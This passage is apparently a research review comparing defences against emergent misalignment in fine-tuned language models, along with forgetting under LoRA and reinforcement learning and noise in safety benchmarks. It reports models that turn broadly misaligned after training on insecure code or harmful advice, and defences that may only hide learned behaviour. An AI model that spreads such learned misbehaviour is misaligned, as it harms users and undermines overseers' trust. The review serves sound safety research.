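In reinforcement learning, by contrast, persona vectors stopped the model from improving. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, rewarding it for correct and well-formatted answers. Without a defence, accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from 66% to 91%, averaged over three seeds. With the persona vector at strength 1 it stayed at 66%, and at strength 5, the setting used in the other experiments, it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model has to write its own answers in reinforcement learning while the vector pushes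 it toward an evil persona, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the dataset supplies the answers. Accuracy still reached 91% with inoculation prompting and with 5% of interleaved data. With the KL penalty it was 88%, 78% or 61%, and the strongest penalty left the model worse at maths than before training.

### How much bad advice the models learned

Kaczér and colleagues give scores on the four harmful datasets for the starting model, plain fine-tuning and each defence. The shares below are calculated from those scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the share of narrow learning kept, then the share of broad misalignment avoided.

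| Training data | KL penalty | Persona vectors | Selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 47% / 92% | 99% / 100% | 102% / 94% |
| Legal advice | 38% / 92% | 17% / 96% | 96% / 97% |
| Medical advice | 69% / 92% | 57% / 100% | 101% / 93% |
| Security advice | 31% / 93% | 29% / 94% | 109% / 95% |

The three defences limit broad misalignment almost equally well, but they differ in how much they interfere with learning. Models trained with selected safety data learned the bad behaviour to within a few points of plain fine-tuning, while those trained with the KL penalty learned between a third and two-thirds less. With persona vectors, models learned insecure code almost fully but very little of the legal or security advice.

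Two rows need some caution. On insecure code, plain fine-tuning produced only 4.0% broad misalignment, so there was little for a defence to prevent. On security advice, 44% of the plain model's answers were incoherent and so couldn't count as misaligned, which makes the measure of narrow learning unreliable there.

The remaining two defences were less effective. The feature-space penalty had almost no effect on broad misalignment. Inoculation prompting prevented about half of it on code and medical advice and about a third on the other two datasets. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) both suggest that it can also hide learning that a cue brings back. Even randomly chosen harmless data prevented 78% to 95% of the misalignment, so selecting the examples explains only a small part of the best method's success,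 mostly on medical advice.

Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of the defences, so we can compare them at equal narrow learning. On medical advice, plain fine-tuning gave 51.7% bad answers on the subject and 19.8% broad misalignment. Three protected models learned at least as much:

| Defence | Bad medical answers | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 52.5% | 10.3% |
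| Persona vectors, $\alpha = 1$ | 52.6% | 2.5% |
| Selected safety data, 5% | 52.4% | 1.5% |

This is much better evidence than the first table, because a failure to learn medical advice can't explain any of the differences. At its usual strength, the KL penalty seemed to avoid 92% of the broad misalignment, but when it let the model learn everything, it avoided only about half. Persona vectors at the mildest strength still avoided 88% without reducing narrow learning.

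On insecure code, the KL penalty works better with $\lambda = 0.03$ than with the usual 0.1. At the lower value, the model kept 97% of the narrow learning and still avoided 88% of the broad misalignment. On legal advice, persona vectors no longer do better than the KL penalty. When both models gave about 9% bad legal answers, broad misalignment was 3.0% with the KL penalty and 3.4% with persona vectors. The model with selected safety data gave 21.7% bad legal answers but only 0.8% broadly misaligned ones.

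The larger model is the clearest case of safety through failure to learn. After plain fine-tuning on medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 64.3% bad medical answers and showed 35.4% broad misalignment. Persona vectors cut broad misalignment to 0.4% but also cut bad medical answers to 3.2%, so the model kept at most 5% of the narrow learning. On legal advice it kept at most 3%. With selected safety data, narrow scores were 87–96% of those from plain fine-tuning, but adding 5% extra data no longer protected the model as well, leaving 7.9% broad misalignment on medical advice. Adding 50% lowered that to 0.4%, with 60.3% bad medical answers.

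### Whether failing to learn bad advice is a fault

It seems odd to rate a defence lower because the model didn't learn to give harmful medical advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) includes a training example in which the reply tells a patient who feels better that they can simply stop taking their antidepressant. Most companies would be glad if a customer's model didn't learn to give such advice.

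Schreiber and Goldstein mention a legitimate use, a model that writes realistic but wrong medical advice to test medical students and is otherwise truthful. But the stronger reason for the criterion is that an experiment can only show that a defence stops bad behaviour from spreading if the model first learns some bad behaviour that could spread. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add that this is a demanding test, because the narrow goal and the safety goal conflict. When a model learns maths, the two goals are largely unrelated.

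The harmless tasks help interpret a low narrow score. With persona vectors, the 7-billion-parameter model learned swapped operators and Faroese at least as well as with plain fine-tuning, so its failure to learn legal advice wasn't general. The vector seems to have blocked the harmful trait itself. A company that wants its models to resist harmful data could reasonably count this as a success, at least for supervised fine-tuning, but it would be wrong to say the vector contained the spread of something the model had learned. The KL penalty wasn't selective in this way, because at the same strength it also kept the model from learning harmless arithmetic.

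### Can a KL penalty keep misalignment narrow?

Anna Soligo and colleagues are more optimistic about KL penalties in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that a model trained with a KL penalty can become misaligned on one subject without becoming misaligned in general.

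Kaczér and colleagues' results on insecure code partly agree with this. On medical advice, their penalty either let misalignment spread a good deal or prevented some of the narrow learning. The choice of prompts for the penalty may matter a great deal. Kaczér and colleagues penalised divergence on the harmful training examples, where the model has to change to learn. A penalty on prompts about other subjects would let the model change on medical questions while discouraging change elsewhere.

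Soligo and colleagues also explain why models don't learn the narrow solution without help. Becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject, and the result is more stable. If so, a defence that keeps the weights close to their starting values could favour the general solution, because it is closer to those values. The narrow solution also seems easy to lose, since Kaczér and colleagues note that misalignment in that work spread again after very little further training without the penalty.

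### Broad misalignment rises as training loss falls

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether training loss alone predicts how misaligned a model becomes. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, each halving of the loss added roughly the same amount of broad misalignment.

They then tried to break this link between loss and alignment by varying the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better alignment than the other, and recorded the largest alignment gap. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap was 16 points on the 24 standard question versions, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour and about 4 on 200 everyday questions. On the 320 questions, the correlation between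 loss and alignment score was 0.84. The relationship between loss and alignment was therefore much the same across schedules, and an apparent exception on a small test mostly disappeared on a larger one. Kaczér and colleagues relied mainly on those 24 versions, so the smaller differences they found between defences may not carry over to other questions.

Misalignment doesn't always increase with learning. When Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, a random 5% of the examples, or about 18 updates at their batch size, produced slightly more broad misalignment than the full dataset. Training on 1% of the examples produced little, so misalignment can develop very early in training and then stop growing.

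But Paulo and colleagues also report a case of reduced learning that could be mistaken for protection. They estimated how much each example contributed to broad misalignment and trained models on only the 20% that contributed least. These models were less broadly misaligned, but their narrow misalignment also fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes with weaker learning of the narrow task. They used twelve runs for each filtering experiment, so this result is unlikely to be due to a single seed.

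Askin and colleagues built an artificial language of tasks and subjects, trained a small GPT-2 model on it from scratch, and then taught the model "misaligned" answers to one task in one subject. These answers followed a different rule for choosing the output and weren't harmful in themselves. Misalignment spread further to other subjects when the model had already known the task well. But the model might also have learned the misaligned answers better on such tasks. To try to remove this effect, they divided misalignment in the other subjects by misalignment in the trained subject. The pattern weakened but remained, so differences in how well the model learned the misaligned answers explained part of it.

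A second experiment varied how many misaligned answers the model saw before it was aligned. On the hardest task, raising their share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the later spread of misalignment beyond the trained subject, from about 7% to 15%. As a proportion of misalignment in the trained subject, spread rose from 20% to 37%. Those figures imply that misalignment in the trained subject rose only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the increase was a real change in how far the behaviour spread. The amount of spread for a given amount of narrow learning isn't fixed, so a defence could in principle reduce it.

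### The early-stopped run a defence has to beat

On legal advice, the KL penalty kept 38% of the narrow learning and avoided 92% of the broad misalignment. As in the invented medical example, these percentages show a benefit only if broad misalignment grows in proportion to narrow learning. If it appears late in training, a run without the penalty might do as well if stopped early, and Askin and colleagues' ratio of broad misalignment to narrow learning wouldn't reveal this.

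Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment often appears late in learning. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds each, and saved copies along the way. For each of the seven runs that became misaligned, they looked for the last copy whose alignment didn't differ significantly from that of a model trained on secure code. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure coding. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of it with one seed and all of it with the other after only eight steps.

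A lower learning rate worked too. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default, the first rate they tried. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

These baselines make some of the results on insecure code much less impressive. With the usual KL penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 47% of the narrow learning, which would be a poor result if stopping early kept 93%. Persona vectors and selected safety data kept about all of it, but even they might do no better than stopping at the right time. Nobody can tell from the published scores, because Kaczér and colleagues trained every model for one epoch at one learning rate and report no intermediate checkpoints from the plain run. The comparison across papers is also loose, because insecure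 code made only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models misaligned with both seeds, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

Harmful medical advice is a much harder case for early stopping. Training on it made all twelve models broadly misaligned, on average after only 39% of the narrow learning, and no copy kept 90% of the learning without misalignment. If the same is true of Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, early stopping couldn't have matched selected safety data, which kept all of the narrow learning and avoided 93% of the spread. I would therefore put more weight on the medical results than on the coding ones.

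Early stopping also has weaknesses. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and Schreiber and Goldstein used the same test to choose the safe copies and to report their results. The right moment to stop also varies between runs. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy had learned 97% of the task with one seed and only 75% with the other. Variation that large is also a reason for caution about Kaczér and colleagues' results on the harmful datasets, which all come from single runs on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

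### A defence compared across its whole range

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their defence, BLOCK-EM, with rival defences at many strengths rather than just one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, to find 20 features that could both cause and undo misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During fine-tuning, a penalty stops those features from moving in the harmful direction and leaves all other features free to change.

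The BLOCK-EM study trained models on six kinds of harmful data and plotted the reduction in broad misalignment against the narrow behaviour that remained. BLOCK-EM did better than the KL penalty, inoculation prompting and persona-vector steering across the range. At one setting it cut broad misalignment by 93% and narrow misalignment by only about 4%, averaged over the six datasets. Penalising randomly chosen features didn't give the same protection, so the choice of features mattered. The tests of SafeLoRA lacked this kind of control. The BLOCK-EM comparison still doesn't include plain fine-tuning stopped early or run at a lower learning rate.

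The protection also weakened with longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained past the first epoch, broad misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the one they had constrained didn't prevent this. In the model where misalignment had returned, they found new features in the same layer that could produce it. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower.

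## LoRA and reinforcement learning compared at equal task performance

Few safety researchers have compared defences across a range of strengths, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with BLOCK-EM. Researchers who study how models lose general abilities, such as common sense and scientific knowledge, make such comparisons more often. They have asked whether LoRA and reinforcement learning preserve old abilities only because they teach the model less.

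### LoRA learns less and forgets less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on maths, using either instructions with answers or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and chose a learning rate for each method separately. They measured learning with 164 programming problems and the GSM8K maths problems, and retention by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

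After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems, and the model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. On tests of older abilities, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. Because the LoRA model learned less, these figures don't show whether LoRA protects those abilities. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model that changes less will forget less, and ask whether LoRA still forgets less when it has learned as much as full fine-tuning.

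The paper's appendix gives scores after different amounts of training, so we can compare models that had learned the new task about equally well. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the score on older abilities, in percent.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | 49.8 / 63.1 | 49.7 / 44.6 |
| Code, raw text | 22.4 / 61.7 | 21.8 / 59.9 |
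| Maths, instructions | 60.7 / 60.7 | 60.4 / 59.8 |
| Maths, raw text | 20.3 / 62.0 | 22.4 / 62.9 |

On code instructions, LoRA's 18.5-point advantage in retention can't come from learning less. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach the task score LoRA reached in four, but even after four epochs the fully fine-tuned model had fallen to 51.2% on older abilities. On raw code, LoRA's advantage shrinks from 7.2 points at the end of training to 1.8 when both methods have learned the same amount, and LoRA needed five times as much text to reach that point. On maths instructions the two methods are almost level, and on raw maths text full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less.

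Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for maths, and that it is hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally. When they trained on a broad mixture of conversations, maths and code, full fine-tuning retained slightly more than LoRA after two epochs, with similar conversational quality. Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA only with longer training.

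### Equal accuracy, less forgetting and some exceptions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tried to compare forgetting in models that had learned equally well. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy. They measured forgetting by how much worse each model had become at predicting words in text like its original training data. The models trained with LoRA forgot less on all six tasks.

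On four of the tasks, every LoRA model was within about 1.1 points of full fine-tuning. On the other two, which test common sense, some LoRA models were more than three points less accurate. The study tried only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap in forgetting. The larger Llama-2 models in the study were the ones Biderman and colleagues had trained, so they aren't independent evidence.

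LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it forgot more at high learning rates, although accuracy on the new task was similar. They also trained each model on all six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA models forgot the earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and the lowest ranks did worst.

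They explain this with what they call intruder dimensions. LoRA often adds a strong new direction to a weight matrix that resembles none of the matrix's original singular directions, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing ones. In a sweep of LoRA learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy. To test whether these directions cause forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training:

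$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the intruder dimension, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its singular vectors. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder dimension. For a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, setting $\lambda = 0.7$ removed a third of the forgetting without changing accuracy. Shrinking original directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

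In these cases, a good part of the forgetting wasn't necessary for learning the task, but the effect varied. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a Llama-2 maths model at rank 256 forgot a third less and lost only 0.1% of its accuracy, while a model at rank 16 lost 15%.

### Trade-off curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's own rewarded answers more likely, instead of training it on answers written by others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, drew a curve through the best combinations of new-task accuracy and average score on six older benchmarks. Their listed settings allow 80 combinations for supervised training and ten for reinforcement learning,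 which left ample room to find good supervised results.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older benchmarks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply for maths. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern. Because the curves compare models at equal accuracy on the new task, a failure to learn can't explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

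The choice of teacher might explain some of the difference. The maths answers for supervised training came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o, and both write differently from a small Qwen model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works, while supervised training strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates, so forgetting depends on how well teacher and student match. In its experiments, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model after both had imitated a larger Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model also beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one hard science test.

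Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, which ordinary supervised training doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four methods, one for each combination of using the model's own answers or external ones and penalising wrong answers or not. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers.

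### The closest correct answer

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and some correct answers are much closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose the starting model's answer to a prompt is correct with probability $q$. For any model $P$ that is always correct,

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0) = \log\frac{1}{q} + D\big(P\,\|\,P_0^{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $P_0^{\text{correct}}$ is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. The second term is zero only if $P$ equals $P_0^{\text{correct}}$. So the smallest possible change is $\log(1/q)$, and a model achieves it by keeping its own preferences among the correct answers.

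In the toy task in *RL's Razor*, a small network classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives probability 0.3 to the label 4, 0.1 each to 0 and 8, and 0.5 to the odd digits. The correct network closest to the starting network gives 0.6 to the label 4 and 0.2 each to 0 and 8, a change of 0.69 nats. A network that labels every even digit 0 is just as accurate but has changed by 2.30 nats.

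Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when they used supervised training on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution, which they call the oracle. This also gave the best trade-off they observed. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

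The advantage therefore seems to come from which correct answers the model learns, and supervised training can have it too. The oracle also clearly shows that a small change can be a real success, because it is the closest solution to the original model that has perfect accuracy. The paper could calculate it only because the toy task has ten possible labels. A language model has far too many possible correct replies to list. The paper proves that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct solution under certain conditions, but neural networks don't generally meet them.

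Reinforcement learning would probably work poorly on a task that the starting model almost never gets right, such as Kaczér and colleagues' arithmetic with swapped operators, because there would be few correct answers to reward.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* proposes that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, whatever the training method. It measures this divergence as $D(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)$, with the starting model first. In the toy task, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34–58%, and measures of activation change explained 52–55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

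*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For the two larger models, the table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

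| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | Reinforcement learning: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

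In three of the six rows, the model learned more from reinforcement learning than from the supervised baseline, and reinforcement learning caused no measurable forgetting. On instruction following, the model learned less from reinforcement learning, which could explain part of the better retention there. The supervised baseline may also be too weak, since Joshi and colleagues removed nearly all of the forgetting in the second row by choosing better settings.

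To see which part of the reinforcement learning algorithm prevents forgetting, Chen and colleagues tried a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, and concluded that it was as resistant to forgetting as the one in the table. But Llama-3.1-8B gained only 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with the algorithm in the table, and a model that learned so little would be expected to forget little.

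Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. The square of that, about 0.27, is far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first assumes a straight line and the second allows a curve. Chen and colleagues also pooled tasks on which divergence has very different scales. Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and no loss on other tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a divergence of only 3.0 after training on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, but lost 14 points.

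Within a single task, KL divergence is more clearly related to forgetting. It separates reinforcement learning from supervised training quite well, but it is a poor guide to which supervised method will forget less. In all six combinations of model and task that Chen and colleagues list, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. They also tested two kinds of supervised training, one on a larger model's answers and one on the starting model's own correct answers. In four of the six combinations, the kind with the smaller divergence forgot more.

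*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar exception with another measure of change. It compares supervised training with a method in which a teacher model corrects the student's own replies. The two methods produced almost the same amount of change, but the models retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance, respectively. The paper also finds very little forgetting after reinforcement learning, though that model's maths accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

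Developers may be able to get this benefit without full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also had models write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained them on the correct ones. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. Training only on answers from the starting model didn't work nearly as well, so it seems to matter that the answers come from the current version of the model.

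### A penalty varied a millionfold

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues traced a curve for a single method, LaLoRA, in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025). LaLoRA applies the idea behind elastic weight consolidation to LoRA's small matrices. It uses examples of older abilities to estimate which weights matter most to them, then penalizes changes to those weights. They varied the strength of the penalty from 1 to 1,000,000 while training Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, and measured retention with the same kinds of common-sense and science questions that Biderman and colleagues used.

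The table compares LaLoRA with a plain L2 penalty, which treats all the LoRA weights as equally important. For each method, it gives results for one setting that favours retention and one that favours learning, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Older abilities | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| L2 penalty, favouring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| L2 penalty, favouring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
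| LaLoRA, favouring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, favouring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |

The strong L2 penalty preserved older abilities best, but it kept at most 74% of LoRA's gain in maths. LaLoRA preserved older abilities nearly as well and lost only 0.8 points of maths accuracy, which is less than the variation between seeds, so its retention is not mainly due to a failure to learn.

LaLoRA's advantage over the plain penalty is smaller when both penalties are weaker. The plain penalty then retained 2.4 points more than LoRA with no loss in maths, and LaLoRA did only slightly better than the plain penalty on both retention and maths. Testing the plain penalty only at its strong setting would have exaggerated the value of estimating which weights matter. Sliwa and colleagues also made that estimate with examples from the same three datasets they used to measure retention, which probably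 helped LaLoRA. In a separate test, though, using examples from just one of the datasets reduced forgetting on all three.

### Safety as the retained behaviour

These studies show that a model can learn a task fully and still keep more of its older abilities, but they mostly measure general abilities. None of the benchmarks that *RL's Razor* uses to measure older abilities tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety datasets but reports only the average over all its tasks, which could hide a large loss of safety. Kim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues report conflicting safety results for LoRA.

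Some studies from 2026 come closer. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models, only one of which saw safety-related text near the end of pretraining. Both refused nearly 90% of harmful requests at the start, and both learned Countdown equally well through reinforcement learning. But the model that had seen the safety text lost less of its tendency to refuse. The study therefore compares retained safety at equal task performance, and it suggests that reinforcement learning on a harmless puzzle doesn't automatically preserve refusals.

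*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots safety against KL divergence as models train on Alpaca. Models with different initial safety training lost different amounts of safety for the same increase in divergence. Because divergence doesn't measure learning, these curves don't show how safe the models were at equal task performance.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures harmful replies, unnecessary refusals and task learning together. Training on stored safety examples made models less harmful than they were at the start, but they also refused many more harmless requests. Training them to match the starting model's output probabilities on stored examples largely preserved their original behaviour. The study compares ways of reusing old data and doesn't compare LoRA or reinforcement learning with other training methods.

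In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) study the reverse case, in which a model learns safety and has to retain its reasoning. Training on the model's own replies gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than training on fixed replies, with the largest gains in small models. This agrees with the results for general abilities, but the same method may not preserve refusals when a model learns maths.

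A direct test could reuse the design of *RL's Razor*. Researchers would train copies of one safety-trained model with LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at many settings, then plot each copy's harmfulness rate and refusals of harmless requests against its accuracy on the new task.

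## Safety scores that mislead: noise, lost ability and changed prompts

A plot of harmfulness against task accuracy can rule out a failure to learn only if neither score is misleading. Even when a study measures learning well, its safety scores can mislead because of chance, because fine-tuning has made the model worse at answering any prompt, or because the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

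### How far a harmfulness rate moves by chance

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a harmfulness rate varies by chance. They tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. Two training runs on the same data end with different weights if they use different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. The model may also pick each token of a reply partly at random, depending on a setting called temperature. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 0.7 it may answer the same request differently each time.

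Across five tests of the same model at a temperature of 0.7, safety scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In response to a request to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a rebuke on one attempt and the requested text on another.

Changing the seed added to the variation. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness rate of Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly ranged from 73% to 82% over five runs with different seeds, a difference of about 40 requests. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, in which case two runs of the same method would differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

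Several of the gains claimed for protective methods are smaller than that. On school maths with Llama-8B, SafeLoRA beat plain LoRA by 3.75 points. On Dolly, the moving average beat well-tuned plain fine-tuning by 1.9 points, and on film reviews Lisa beat plain fine-tuning on a smaller dataset by 4.5 points. Each figure compares only two models. Chance is much less likely to explain the largest effects, such as the 30-point drop in harmfulness from merging on Farn and colleagues' medical task, or the 46 points for A-GEM on coding.

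Nine points is a pessimistic estimate of the noise, since it was the largest gap and occurred at rates near 80%. The score of a model that gives harmful replies 5% of the time has less room to vary. A longer list of safety prompts makes one model's score more precise, but it doesn't show what score another training run would have produced.

Temperature also makes it risky to compare rates across papers, because benchmark papers have used values from 0.01 to 1.0. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no visible difference for Mistral. Even for Llama, the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team using only one seed might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

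The company's safeguards can also affect a commercial model's score. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same harmless data, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. If so, you can't tell from the score whether fine-tuning damaged the model's own refusals.

### Separating misalignment from lost ability

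A model may fail a safety test because it has misunderstood the request. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a relative, the fine-tuned Llama model produced a sentence about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, although a toxicity detector gave it only 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for Mistral's list of insults. Single-letter answers from models trained on multiple-choice questions caused the same kind of error. Lost ability can also make a model look safer if its replies are too confused to be harmful.

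In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that tries to separate emergent misalignment from lost ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested the models on up to 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, since bad answers to those would only show that the model had learned what it was trained on.

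For each behaviour, they compare the rate of bad replies before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because 60% is halfway between 20% and the worst possible score, 100%. A negative value means the model improved.

Two judges also score each reply for coherence, and Domingues and colleagues exclude the incoherent ones. Suppose a model gives 30 harmful replies, 40 good ones and 30 incoherent ones. Its harmfulness rate is 30% of all replies but 43% of the coherent ones, so a study that divides by all replies would make the model look safer because it was often incoherent. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as safe replies to dangerous requests but exclude them when a question has a correct answer, so a model can't improve its hallucination score by declining to answer.

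They measure capability separately, with science questions, school maths and instruction-following tests. If a model becomes more misaligned and also loses more than five points of capability, they flag the result as doubtful.

The best safeguard is a matched benign control, a second copy of each model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with good answers instead of bad ones. Twelve of the thirteen datasets had one. If fine-tuning itself had caused the bad behaviour, the controls would show it too. The average shift was 0.233 for models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls. Lost ability could most easily affect the behaviours where the judge compares a reply with a correct answer, but it explains little of the gap there. In those comparisons, the models trained on bad answers lost an average of 1.4 points of capability, and the controls gained 0.1.

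Individual models are harder to interpret. In the table, changes in capability, coherence and refusal are in percentage points. The last two columns show how much of the trained behaviour each model learned from the two datasets that directly teach hallucination and sycophancy.

| Model | Overall shift | Capability | Coherence | Refusal | Trained hallucination | Trained sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
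| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
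| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Qwen3.8-27B learned nothing measurable of the hallucination or sycophancy it was trained on, so there was little to spread. This makes it look almost immune to emergent misalignment when judged by the overall shift alone. Domingues and colleagues confirm that training converged, and suggest that LoRA had less effect on this model because of its unusual design. Their LoRA set-up changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, and did not change the mechanism that the other 48 use instead.

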